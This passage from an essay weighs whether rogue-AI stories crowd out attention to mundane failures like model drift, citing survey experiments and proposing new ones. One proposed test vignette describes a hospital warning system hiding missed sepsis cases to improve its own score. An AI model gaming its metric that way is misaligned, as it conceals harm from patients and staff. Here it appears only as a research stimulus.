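People who think rogue-AI stories help can point to that inquiry. A frightening incident attracts money, reporters and senators, and some of the measures people then demand also help against failures without an agent. Logs, independent testing, public incident reports and the ability to switch a system off would help a hospital with a drifting alarm as much as a laboratory with a disobedient agent. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent loss of concern about other harms, and in their first experiment concern about AI's capability to cause them rose slightly. On this view, drift gets little attention because it is dull, and it would get no more if nobody talked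 about superintelligence.

Rogue-AI stories could also hurt by teaching people to look for the wrong things, even if the amount of attention people can give isn't fixed. Someone who has learned that dangerous AI is AI with bad aims may feel reassured when investigators find no such aims. A company can then truthfully say that its system did only what it was built to do, although this is also true when a system fails through drift. The two kinds of failure also need different remedies. Checking a model for hidden plans would not reveal that its risk scores have been wrong since the patients changed. The cause people have in mind may also affect what they will pay for, as LeBoeuf and Norton's experiment with the crashed computer suggested.

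The evidence so far counts against the claim that doom talk makes people care less about familiar harms. The worry that it teaches people to look for the wrong thing is more plausible, but no poll or message test published by October 2026 seems to have examined it by comparing responses to a rogue AI and to an AI accident that did the same damage. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments come closest, but they included no headlines about accidents.

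Such a test would be easy to run. Participants could read that a hospital's warning system had missed 200 patients with sepsis. In one version, the system had hidden the cases to improve its own score. In another, an employee had tampered with it. In a third, the hospital's mix of patients had changed and nobody had updated the system. Researchers would then ask participants how angry they were, how serious the harm was and who, if anyone, was to blame.

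Researchers could test for crowding out by showing a story about rogue AI to half of a new group, then asking everyone to divide $10 million between guarding against disobedient systems and checking ordinary ones for drift. If those who read the story gave less to the checks than those who didn't, the story would have drawn money away from the checks, even if everyone still rated drift as a serious problem.
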